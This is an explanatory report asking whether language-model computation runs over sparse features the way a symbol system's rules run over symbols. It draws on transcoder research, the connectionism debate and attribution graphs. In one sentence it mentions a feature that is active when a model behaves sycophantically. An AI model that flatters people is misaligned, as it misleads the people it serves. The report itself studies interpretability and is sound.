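# Does transformer computation run over sparse features as a symbol system's rules run over symbols?

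## What are transformers, sparse features and transcoders?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in almost all current language models. Its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them directly. Since about 2023, researchers have had workable methods for breaking those lists down into sparse features, which are components that stay inactive on most text and often respond to something a person can name, such as Polish surnames or basketball. This report is about whether the transformer's computation also operates on those features.

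In a classical symbol system, such as a program that adds numbers digit by digit, the rules apply to the symbols, and the symbols determine what happens next. Features would have to do the same in a transformer. A good label is no evidence that they do, because a feature can track something without affecting the computation, just as a speedometer needle tracks a car's speed without helping to move the car.

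### From a prompt to a prediction

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave a small 18-layer language model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model assigned a 65% probability to "basketball" as the next word.

To get there, the model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a learned table and retrieves a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From this point on there is a running vector at every token position, the residual stream, and each layer works by adding something to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer *i* as

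$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}$$

where **r** is the residual stream, **a** is what the attention layer adds and **m** is what the MLP layer adds. Researchers say that a layer "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the vector by learned weights, and "writes to" it when it adds its result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and every layer communicates through it.

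At the last position of the Jordan prompt, the stream starts as the vector for the word "of", which contains nothing about Jordan. Only the attention layers can bring in information about Jordan from earlier positions. For each position, an attention layer computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, over that position and all earlier ones. It then copies in a mixture of information from those positions in proportion to the weights.

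An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer passes the vector at each position separately through a row of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers and applies a nonlinear function, which in the simplest case replaces negative results with zero. The neuron then adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by the result. Because of the nonlinear function, a neuron can respond to a mention of Jordan together with a request for a sport, but not respond when only one of them is present.

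After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities, and "basketball" gets the highest one. We can inspect every number in this process, but it is hard to say what any of them represents.

### Neurons, superposition and features

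Many single neurons are hard to study because they respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, spread over many neurons, and letting these directions be only nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this when the features are rarely active, because such features seldom interfere with one another.

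A sparse feature is an attempt to recover one of those directions. Each feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. The more closely the model's current state matches the encoder direction, the higher the feature's activation, a single number that is zero on most tokens. When the feature is active, it writes its decoder direction, scaled by the activation. The two directions can differ, so a feature might detect the name "Michael Jordan" and write a vector that raises the score of "basketball".

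### Describing a state and predicting a step

Researchers first found such features at scale with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts a vector of the model's activity into a long list of feature activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from the few that aren't. Bricken's group studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP layer, concentrating on a set of 4,096 features. A successful reconstruction shows that a few features are enough to describe the model's state, but not that the model uses them. Bricken and colleagues asked, without taking a side, whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

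A transcoder has nearly the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's *output* from that layer's *input*, again through a few active features. On the Jordan prompt, a sparse autoencoder might show that a basketball feature is present after some MLP layer. A transcoder for that layer could be used to propose how the feature got there, by identifying the features that responded to the layer's input and together produced its output. This fits the question about symbols much better, since a symbol system's rules specify how one state produces the next. But an explanation of how a state arose is a riskier claim than a description of the state, and it may be wrong even when the description is accurate.

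The standard per-layer transcoder, which covers one MLP layer, comes from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*:

$$\mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}\right) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here **x** is the vector that enters the MLP layer at one token position, and TC(**x**) is the transcoder's prediction of what the layer will add to the residual stream there. Each row of the matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub> is the encoder direction of one feature, and **b**<sub>enc</sub> holds one number per feature that shifts its threshold. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and its outputs are the feature activations. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the decoder direction of one feature. The last term, **b**<sub>dec</sub>, is a vector that is the same for every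 input.

Suppose a feature's threshold number is −1. If its encoder direction matches the input with a strength of 3, its activation is 3 + (−1) = 2, and the transcoder adds twice the feature's decoder direction to the prediction. If the match is only 0.5, the sum is negative, so the activation is zero and the feature adds nothing.

A transcoder is itself an MLP layer, but it is far wider than the layer it approximates and has far fewer units active at once. The transcoders that researchers now use on the Qwen-3 language models have 163,840 features each, according to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026). In training, Dunefsky's group minimised the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the original layer's output, plus a penalty on the total activation of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. This objective does not compare the transcoder's internal steps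 with those of the original layer's neurons.

### What the first transcoders showed

Two earlier groups had suggested transcoders without exploring them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda did so because of a problem with sparse autoencoders. If one autoencoder describes the state before an MLP layer and another the state after it, the path from a feature in the first to a feature in the second runs through a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The effect measured on one prompt may therefore differ on another. In their example, a feature for Polish surnames seems to activate a later feature. Measuring this on one prompt doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the later feature stays off on other prompts where the Polish surname feature is active.

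With transcoders, the direct influence of one feature on a later one at the same token is the product of two factors. The first is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the prompt. The second is a fixed number that depends only on learned weights and measures how well the earlier feature's decoder direction lines up with the later feature's encoder direction. This number is the closest thing in the method to a rule, because it is the amount by which each unit of the earlier feature's activation pushes the later feature up or down on any text. It describes the transcoders, and applies to the model only to the extent that the transcoders are faithful to it.

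Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much such connections can reveal about a feature. They picked features at random from a transcoder for GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer model, and tried to work out what each one responds to without reading any of the text that activates it. One feature in layer 8 received input from features for semicolons, an opening bracket, surnames and years such as 1973. They guessed that it responds to semicolons inside bracketed academic citations. When they then read the text, the guess was right, which is a good result for the method.

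A second study had more mixed results. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small gives higher probability to endings above 37, and an MLP layer near the end of the model is responsible for much of this preference. With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features reproduced this behaviour better than the same number of neurons, but adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. That feature raised the score of every possible ending about equally, which doesn't help in comparing years, and it may be a by-product of the transcoder's training that corresponds to nothing GPT-2 does. The complete transcoder also performed worse on the task than the original model.

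Later comparisons have mostly favoured transcoders over sparse autoencoders. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) had a language model write a description of each feature, then asked a language model to identify, from the description alone, the passages on which the feature is active. In Pythia-160M, a small model, the answers were right 78.7% of the time for transcoder features and 70.2% for autoencoder features. However, the plain transcoder raised the model's prediction error slightly more than the autoencoder did, by 1.23% against 1.10%. A variant with an extra linear path from input to output raised it by only 0.73%. That path does part of the layer's job outside the features, which is a difficulty for the view that the features do all of it.

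Testing whether the features are real parts of the model requires a model whose parts are known in advance, not a check of how readable the features are. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built such a model in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time, which made the neurons themselves sparse and mostly easy to read. They then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, each with the right number of features and the right sparsity, and checked how closely the learned decoder directions matched the vectors that the neurons write. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder averaged 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465.

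So the transcoder comes closer to the true units. But it recovered them only roughly, even though its normalised error in predicting the layer's output was just 0.01 and the conditions were much easier than those in an ordinary language model.

Work from 2026 has also complicated the case against neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in the model Llama 3.1 8B are enough to reproduce nearly all of its behaviour in choosing verb forms that agree with their subjects. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged only by their strongest activations. Neurons do worse when weaker activations are included, and much worse on narrow concepts. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature for a phrase contained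 that phrase 75.6% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the best neuron almost never did.

In the same comparison, many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons, with matching encoder and decoder directions. In late layers, these near-copies account for over half of all feature activations. There is good reason to count them as parts of the model, because the neurons they copy certainly are. It is much less clear whether the other features are parts of the model.

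### How the claim could fail with every feature readable

Even if every feature in a transcoder had a clear and correct label, the model might not compute over those features.

The transcoder might produce the right output by a different mechanism from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues, who extended the method to transcoders whose features write to several layers, concede that even one with no error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function. The difference would then show up on unfamiliar text, or when someone changes the features.

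Some of the model's computation might also happen outside the features. A transcoder never predicts an MLP layer's output perfectly, and in the real model the later layers also receive the part it missed. A transcoder doesn't model attention patterns either. Dunefsky's method takes them as given, although on the Jordan prompt they determine whether any information about Jordan reaches the last word.

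Finally, the connections between features might not generalise. A rule for adding 6 and 9 applies wherever those digits appear, but a connection found on one prompt may hold only for that prompt. The fixed weights between features don't rule this out, because some of the largest weights connect features that are never active together on ordinary text.

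## What must be true for a system's operations to run over its symbols?

Researchers were already comparing neural networks with symbol systems in the 1980s, when many hoped that connectionism, which models thinking with networks of simple connected units, would replace the theory that thinking is computation on symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) defended the older theory in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, and to do so they had to define a symbol system. They called systems that meet their definition Classical. The definition is strict enough to exclude some systems whose internal symbols anyone could read.

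Connectionists and classicists agreed that networks have meaningful internal states. Connectionists assigned meanings to nodes, which are single units or groups of units, while classicists assigned them to expressions, such as strings of symbols in a computer's memory. They disagreed about how the things that carry meaning relate to one another. Nodes can only excite or inhibit one another, whereas an expression can contain other expressions as parts.

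Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network can be a symbol system. A network with the right connections can carry out every operation of an ordinary computer, and it is then a symbol system at one level of description and a network at a lower one. So the answer for transformers depends on how their meaningful states take part in the computation, not on the fact that they consist of neurons and weights.

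### The two conditions

One of the two conditions that define a Classical system is that its representations have combinatorial structure. Some representations are simple and others are made of simpler ones, and the meaning of a complex representation depends on what its parts mean and how they are arranged. For example, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" differ in meaning because they arrange the same parts differently.

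A set of active features doesn't record which features belong together. Suppose a system represents the belief that John loves Mary by activating three features, one for John as subject, one for loving and one for Mary as object. To represent that Bill hates Sally as well, it activates three more. But the same six features would be active for the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. More specialised features, such as one for being the person who loves Mary, would remove the ambiguity, but Fodor and Pylyshyn estimate that the system would then need about as many features as a language has sentences.

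The other condition is that processes must be sensitive to the structure of the representations. A Classical operation applies to any representation with a certain form and turns it into one with another form. For example, one rule takes any expression of the form "P and Q" and produces P. It turns "A and B" into "A", and it turns "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" into "A or B or C". The rule doesn't depend on what the letters mean or how long the two halves are.

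Fodor and Pylyshyn intend both conditions as claims about physical machinery. Each simple symbol must correspond to a physical state, and the relation between an expression and its parts must correspond to a physical relation between states. They describe building complex states step by step. To encode "(A and B) and C", the system joins the state for A to the state for B, then joins the result to the state for C by the same physical relation.

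The physical properties that encode the structure must also be the ones that make the system behave as it does. A system is not Classical if it has symbolic expressions but its operation doesn't depend on their structure. For example, a calculator might print every number it handles on a paper strip inside its case, but work out its answers with gears that never touch the strip. We could follow the whole calculation by reading the strip, but the calculator wouldn't be operating on the printed numbers.

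The definition doesn't require the rules to be written down anywhere in the system, because the way the machine works can embody them. It also doesn't require a central controller, and the operations can run one at a time or all at once. So a transformer could still qualify even though it processes many positions in parallel and nobody can find a list of rules in its weights.

### Two machines that infer A from "A and B"

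To show the difference, Fodor and Pylyshyn describe two machines that draw the same inference.

The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the tape, the machine writes P. If "A and B" appears, it writes "A", and if "C and D" appears, it writes "C" by the same mechanism. The expression "A and B" on the tape literally contains the symbol "A".

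The connectionist machine is a network of labelled nodes. A connection runs from node 1, labelled "A and B", to node 2, labelled "A", so exciting node 1 excites node 2. This machine also infers A from "A and B", but node 2 is not a part of node 1. To infer C from "C and D", the machine would need another pair of nodes and another connection.

The labels on the nodes play no role in how the machine runs. This is easy to miss in a diagram, because the label on node 1 contains the label on node 2. If we relabelled node 1 "It is raining" and node 2 "It is Tuesday", the inference would look absurd, but the machine would go through exactly the same states as before. Changing the symbols on the tape, by contrast, changes what the tape machine does. Even replacing an expression with a synonym can change its computation, because the tape machine responds to the expression's form and not to its meaning.

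In a footnote, Fodor and Pylyshyn add that labels can matter when someone builds the machine. Engineers may use them to decide which nodes to connect, as in Dana Ballard's theorem-proving network. The labels then help explain why the machine has those connections, though they still have no effect while it runs.

The labels on sparse features lack even that historical role, because researchers attach them after training. The same is true of the labels in attribution graphs, which are diagrams researchers draw of how features influence one another on a prompt. These graphs look much like the machine with labelled nodes.

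### Three tests for sparse features

Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about theories of the human mind and gave no procedure for checking a trained network. But their condition on processes and their claim about causes suggest three tests that sparse features would have to pass. The tests do not appear in their paper.

**The features must be what the next step responds to.** If we erase "A and B" from the tape, the machine doesn't write "A", and if we write "A and B" in by hand, it writes "A". Likewise, adding or removing a feature should change what the next step does. Suppose a model has a feature for French text, but the next layer responds only to another pattern of activity that also occurs with French. Observation can't reveal this, because the two always occur together. Someone has to change one while leaving the other as it was.

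**The next step must depend almost entirely on the features.** In an ordinary computer, the voltage that stands for a 1 is never exactly at its nominal value. The symbols don't capture these small deviations, but the next circuit ignores them. The part of a layer's output that a transcoder misses might be equally harmless, or later layers might rely on it. The size of the missed part doesn't determine how much it affects later layers. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't say how much outside influence is too much, because their idealised tape machine has none.

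**The same operation must apply wherever its condition is met.** The tape machine treats every expression of the form "P and Q" alike. For a connection between two features, the condition is that the earlier feature is active. One unit of its activation should then change the later feature's activation by the same amount in a recipe as in a legal contract, unless another feature accounts for the difference.

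Combinatorial structure is a further requirement that these tests do not cover. The machine with labelled nodes could pass all three and still not be Classical, because its nodes have no parts.

### A network that turns active sentences into passive ones

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network can't have structured representations unless it implements a Classical machine. Their main example was a network in which each concept has its own node, and they held that spreading each concept over many units would make no relevant difference.

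Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objected that if this argument held for every network, it would also hold for networks that implement an ordinary computer, and everyone agrees that those networks can have structured representations. He thought the mistake was in the step from single nodes to distributed representations, in which many units together represent a concept and each unit also helps represent other concepts. If a concept's pattern can vary with its position in a sentence, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" can have different codes even though both use the same units.

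A classicist could reply that a system can store the structure without using it. Chalmers had tested this in 1990 with sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passive forms, such as "Michael is loved by John". Five choices each for the subject, the verb and the object gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones.

A first network learned to compress each sentence. It took in three codes of 13 numbers each, passed these 39 numbers through a middle layer of 13 units, and learned to reproduce all 39 as its output. After training, the 13 numbers in the middle layer served as a code for the three items together. Chalmers had arranged each sentence as a tree. Where a branch led to further branches, the code for those branches went back into the network as one of its three inputs, so a whole sentence ended up as 13 numbers. The trained network could turn the codes of all 250 sentences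 back into the original sentences.

A second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, then learned to convert the code of an active sentence directly into the code of its passive form. Chalmers trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs and tested it on the 50 held-out active sentences. Every output decoded to the correct passive sentence. The reverse conversion, from passive to active, also worked every time.

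A network that had only memorised its 75 pairs would have done no better than chance on the held-back sentences. Chalmers concluded that the network was sensitive to the structure of the sentences although, unlike a Classical system, it did not first have to extract "John", "loves" or "Michael" from the code.

The experiment was small. The network was trained on 60% of the possible sentences, and the rest followed the same pattern and almost certainly contained no new words. Chalmers said that people learn such transformations from far fewer examples, and he didn't offer the network as a model of learning. His claim that it works without extracting the parts rests on its design, which has no separate extraction step. He doesn't examine what the 13 hidden units compute in his 1993 account, so they may have learned to separate the words.

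In the experiment, a trained decoder recovered the words from the 13 numbers without error. It would have done so whether the second network separated the words internally or converted the code as a whole, so its success doesn't show which the network did. Likewise, recovering features from a transformer's activations with a sparse autoencoder doesn't show whether the transformer operates on those features separately.

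### Do the parts have to be physically present?

Also in 1990, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin published a reply to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who had proposed a way of storing structured expressions in vectors. They gave a stricter definition of a symbol's parts, which *Language of Thought* (Aydede, 1997) quotes: one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token an expression is to produce a physical instance of it, such as by writing it down. Anyone who writes "Jack loves Jill" has also written "Jack", but the 13 numbers for "John loves Michael" need not contain the 13 numbers for "John".

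They demanded explicit parts because they held that a part the system hasn't physically produced can't cause anything, so no process can be sensitive to it. Aydede thinks they assert this without arguing for it. He takes the claim to be about what is physically possible, so experiments could show it to be false, and nobody yet knew whether they would. He also treats explicit parts as a detail of implementation. If a system has structured representations and its processes are sensitive to that structure, he counts it as a symbol system however it encodes them. On this view, Chalmers's network, if it works as described, would be a new kind of symbol system and not an alternative to one.

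Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a vector has no unique set of parts. The vector (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1), but also of (2, 0) and (1, 1). Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replied that written sentences have the same problem. We could cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". The usual division is right because of how the system that reads the sentence works, and a network's wiring can likewise single out one way of splitting a vector.

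This is a good reply, and it implies that a sparse feature's direction in the residual stream counts as a part of the model's state if the model's later steps respond to it. It isn't enough that an autoencoder or a transcoder can split the state that way.

A further objection from Fodor and McLaughlin concerns systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think "John loves the girl" can also think "the girl loves John". They held that a theory must explain why this has to be so, not just show that it is possible. A connectionist can build a network in which the ability to represent either thought comes with the ability to represent the other, but could use the same materials to build one in which the ability to represent the first comes with the ability to represent something unrelated. In a symbol system, they argued, systematicity follows from how the system forms its expressions.

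Chalmers called it a red herring that someone could wire a network to lack systematicity, since a differently wired human brain might lack it too. He thought connectionists had to show that a network of the right kind would develop systematicity under any reasonable conditions of learning. He admitted that they had no such account, because psychologists understood development too poorly. Guarini answered that Smolensky's scheme does guarantee systematicity. A network that can combine any filler with any role, and has the codes for Jack, Jill and loving, can form "Jill loves Jack" as well as "Jack loves Jill".

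Chalmers is right that we can't judge a well-wired network by the existence of badly wired ones. But the demand for an explanation still has some force, because his 50 correct answers show that the network generalises but not how. A transformer may likewise give correct answers on many kinds of text because it applies one operation throughout, or because its training covered each kind separately. So the third test concerns the operation, and correct outputs alone are not enough to pass it.

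The argument over these models didn't end in agreement. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), no major supporter of the Classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity without a Classical system. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that their conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples, including Chalmers's.

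### Symbolic functions without symbolic computation

Smolensky accepts that much of thinking consists of functions from symbol structures to symbol structures, but he denies that the steps in between are operations on symbols. He writes in *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (2012) that "symbolic functions are computed, but not by symbolic computation". The network manipulates the activity of individual neurons, which has no meaning on its own. The meaningful items are patterns over many neurons, and no step of the computation handles them as units.

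His method, the tensor product, treats each part of an expression as a filler in a role, such as Jack in the role of subject. The filler and the role each have a vector. The method binds them by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's. The code for the whole expression is the sum of the results for all its parts.

This small example records only who loves whom. Let Jack be (1, 1) and Jill be (1, −1). Let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved person be (1, −1). Jack as lover gives the four products (1, 1, 1, 1), and Jill as the loved person gives (1, −1, −1, 1). Adding them gives (2, 0, 0, 2), which is the code for "Jack loves Jill". The other three codes follow in the same way.

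| Lover | Loved person | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Jill | (2, 0, 0, 2) |
| Jill | Jack | (2, 0, 0, −2) |
| Jack | Jack | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| Jill | Jill | (2, 0, −2, 0) |

The lover is easy to read off from two averages, one of the first two numbers and one of the last two. For (2, 0, 0, 2), these averages are (1, 1), which stands for Jack.

Now suppose the network has to swap the two people. A symbolic program would find the lover and the loved person and exchange them. The network only has to reverse the sign of the second and fourth numbers, which it can do without identifying Jack or Jill. This turns (2, 0, 0, 2) into (2, 0, 0, −2), the code for "Jill loves Jack", and gives the correct answer for every row of the table.

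Smolensky proved that a large class of functions on tree-shaped expressions works like this, with each function needing only one linear step (multiplying by fixed numbers, then adding). One of his examples turns the grammatical structure of "Few world leaders are admired by George Bush" into a representation of its meaning, with Bush as the one who admires. His proof shows what suitable weights could do, but doesn't establish whether a trained transformer works this way.

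Testing the little network by intervention could also be misleading. Suppose a researcher removes Jack as lover from "Jack loves Jill" by subtracting (1, 1, 1, 1). That leaves (1, −1, −1, 1), and reversing the second and fourth signs gives (1, 1, −1, −1), the code for Jill as lover. A rule about Jack and Jill would give the same result. But any other way of splitting the four numbers would also have passed this check, because removing a part before a linear step always removes that part's share of the result. Passing the check is therefore no reason to think that Jack and Jill are the parts that matter.

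Nonlinear steps are more informative than linear ones. A neuron that outputs zero until a certain weighted sum of its inputs becomes positive treats that sum differently from every other combination of those inputs. If features match the sums that such neurons respond to, that is much better evidence that the features are part of the computation. The neurons in a transformer's MLP layers work this way, and transcoders approximate these layers.

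Smolensky's position also suggests how a transcoder may differ from the model it imitates. A transcoder has a separate unit for each feature, with its own activation, so its features are explicitly present in the sense that Fodor and McLaughlin required. The original model may instead compute the same function with neurons that each contribute to many features, as Smolensky's networks do. We could therefore find clear symbols in the transcoder even if the model has none.

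### From readable to used

Chalmers (2025) returned to these questions for language models in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguishes two kinds of principle that philosophers use to decide what an internal state represents. On an information principle, a state represents whatever its activity correlates with, so a unit that is active when the input contains cats represents cats. On a use principle, what a state represents depends on its later effects, such as making the system talk about cats or look for them. Many philosophers now combine the two, because correlation works poorly for abstract ideas such as democracy and use often leaves several interpretations open.

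The usual label for a sparse feature is based on information, because it summarises the text on which the feature is active. Chalmers describes how researchers could build a "feature log" from such labels by running a sparse autoencoder alongside a model and recording which features are active at every token. His example is an autoencoder that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of them seemed interpretable.

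Such a log could record that the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active without showing whether the model is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Another feature is active when the model is being sycophantic, but a model can flatter someone without having a concept of sycophancy, so the feature may mark a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than an idea the model works with. Chalmers also imagines a more ambitious log that links earlier states to the later ones they helped produce. Those causal links would bring it closer to what the comparison with symbol systems requires. He says researchers don't yet have broad, reliable methods even for logging the states.

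He also points out that goals and beliefs can help explain a system that isn't built around symbols for them. A log that helped people predict a model would be valuable, but its usefulness wouldn't show that the model computes over its entries.

One of his examples does test whether a network uses a state that can be read from its activity. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the positions of the pieces from the network's activity. A probe could tell, for instance, whether there was a black piece on the square e4, but this showed only that the information was available. The researchers then changed the activity so that the probe would report a white piece on e4, and the network's next moves suited a board with a white piece there.

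In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose five principles for research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. One is to distinguish between the information that someone could decode from a state and the part of it that later steps use. The paper reports no new experiments and relies on earlier work, much of it in neuroscience. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see. Language models can also encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require, and how accurately a probe reads a property is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depends on it.

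Hu and colleagues warn that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. When scientists temporarily silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits, so its immediate effect is larger than the region's own contribution. In transformers, the error can go the other way. When researchers remove an attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer, later parts of the model sometimes compensate, so the measured effect is smaller than the head's normal contribution.

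The choice of unit is also a hypothesis. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model can learn different features, even when those features span the same regions of the model's activity. This is a problem for the comparison with symbols, because a rule needs definite symbols to apply to. If two equally good autoencoders learn different features, either at most one has found the units the model uses, or the model doesn't compute over individual features.

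Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers first state which operation a component performs, then work out where changing it should have effects, how large they should be, and what should stay the same. A claim that one feature activates another can meet this standard if it includes a numerical effect size that researchers can check against the model.

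## How does an attribution graph trace one feature's effect on another?

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one prediction on one prompt. Most of its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on the prompt and the likely next tokens. Each arrow, or edge, has a number showing how strongly one node raised or lowered another node's value. The usual method, published by Ameisen and colleagues in March 2025, is to train a transcoder, use it to build a modified copy of the model that behaves identically on the chosen prompt, and compute the edges inside that copy.

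### Cross-layer transcoders

Language models often strengthen the same piece of information in several consecutive layers. Per-layer transcoders then need a separate feature for it in each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to shorten such paths. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. In the Copenhagen graph, features in layer 1 replaced the whole chain. The graph is easier to read, but it may leave out steps the model takes.

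The encoder computes the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

Here **x**<sup>ℓ</sup> is the residual stream at layer ℓ and one token position. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero (McDougall, Conmy et al., *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Each feature has its own learned threshold.

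The decoder then predicts the output of the MLP layer at ℓ by adding up what all features at that layer and earlier ones write to it:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

A feature that reads at layer 3 has one decoder vector for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on up to the last layer.

As with a per-layer transcoder, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

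$$L = \sum_{\ell}\left\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}-\mathbf{y}^{\ell}\right\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\left(c\,\|\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here **y**<sup>ℓ</sup> is the true MLP output. In the penalty, tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to it than a moderately active one, and the total is close to a count of the active features. The formula multiplies each activation by the overall length of the feature's decoder vectors because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors. The constant λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy, and *c* sets how quickly tanh levels off.

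The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from October 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7%.

### Running the model on features alone

The most direct test of whether the features are enough is to run the model without its MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues do this with a "replacement model", in which the transcoder supplies every MLP output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes computing the feature activations at each layer, then substituting the reconstruction for the true output. The attention layers still run as usual, computing new attention patterns from the resulting residual stream.

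Small errors can grow in this model. If the reconstruction at layer 2 is slightly wrong, the features at layer 3 receive a slightly wrong vector, of a kind the transcoder was not trained on, so their output may be worse.

With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original 18-layer model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to exclude trivial predictions. This probably makes the score lower than it would be on ordinary text. It also excludes the original model's mistakes, so we can't tell from this result whether the replacement model would make the same ones.

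The score rose with the number of features, and a better transcoder might raise it much further. But on half of the prompts, this transcoder's features couldn't replace the MLP layers. A symbol system, by contrast, would still work if we removed everything except its symbols and rules.

Reconstructing each layer more accurately also doesn't always make the whole replacement model work better. Shabalin and Piotrowski built two replacement models for Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open models. One used transcoders, and the other used only the most active neurons in each layer, with a trained linear correction to each layer's output. The neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately, but their replacement model's predictions were closer to the original's. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't matter for the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat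 favours the neurons, because the correction was trained partly to match the original's predictions, and transcoders normally aren't.

### A copy that is exact on one prompt

A model that gives a different answer half the time can't explain how the original reached its answer on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its activity, and use the recording to adjust the replacement model:

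- **Attention patterns.** The copy uses the recorded patterns and doesn't compute its own.
- **Normalisation.** Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the vector by a number that reflects its overall size. The copy uses the recorded numbers.
- **Errors.** At every token position and layer, the copy adds whatever the transcoder missed. If the MLP layer's true output was (3, 1) and the transcoder predicts (2.5, 1.2), the copy adds (0.5, −0.2).

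*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that each of these additions appears in the graph as an error node, with one for each position and layer. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method does not account for what produced them.

With these adjustments, the copy's activity matches the original's exactly. Both models start from the same token vectors. The first attention layer has the same input and attention pattern in both, so it adds the same vectors to the residual stream. The transcoder's output plus the error equals the original MLP's output, so the next layer also receives the same input in both models. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the final prediction.

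This argument does not depend on the transcoder being accurate. A transcoder with random weights would also give an exact match, because enormous error terms would make up the difference. The match is therefore not evidence that the features account for any of the model's computation.

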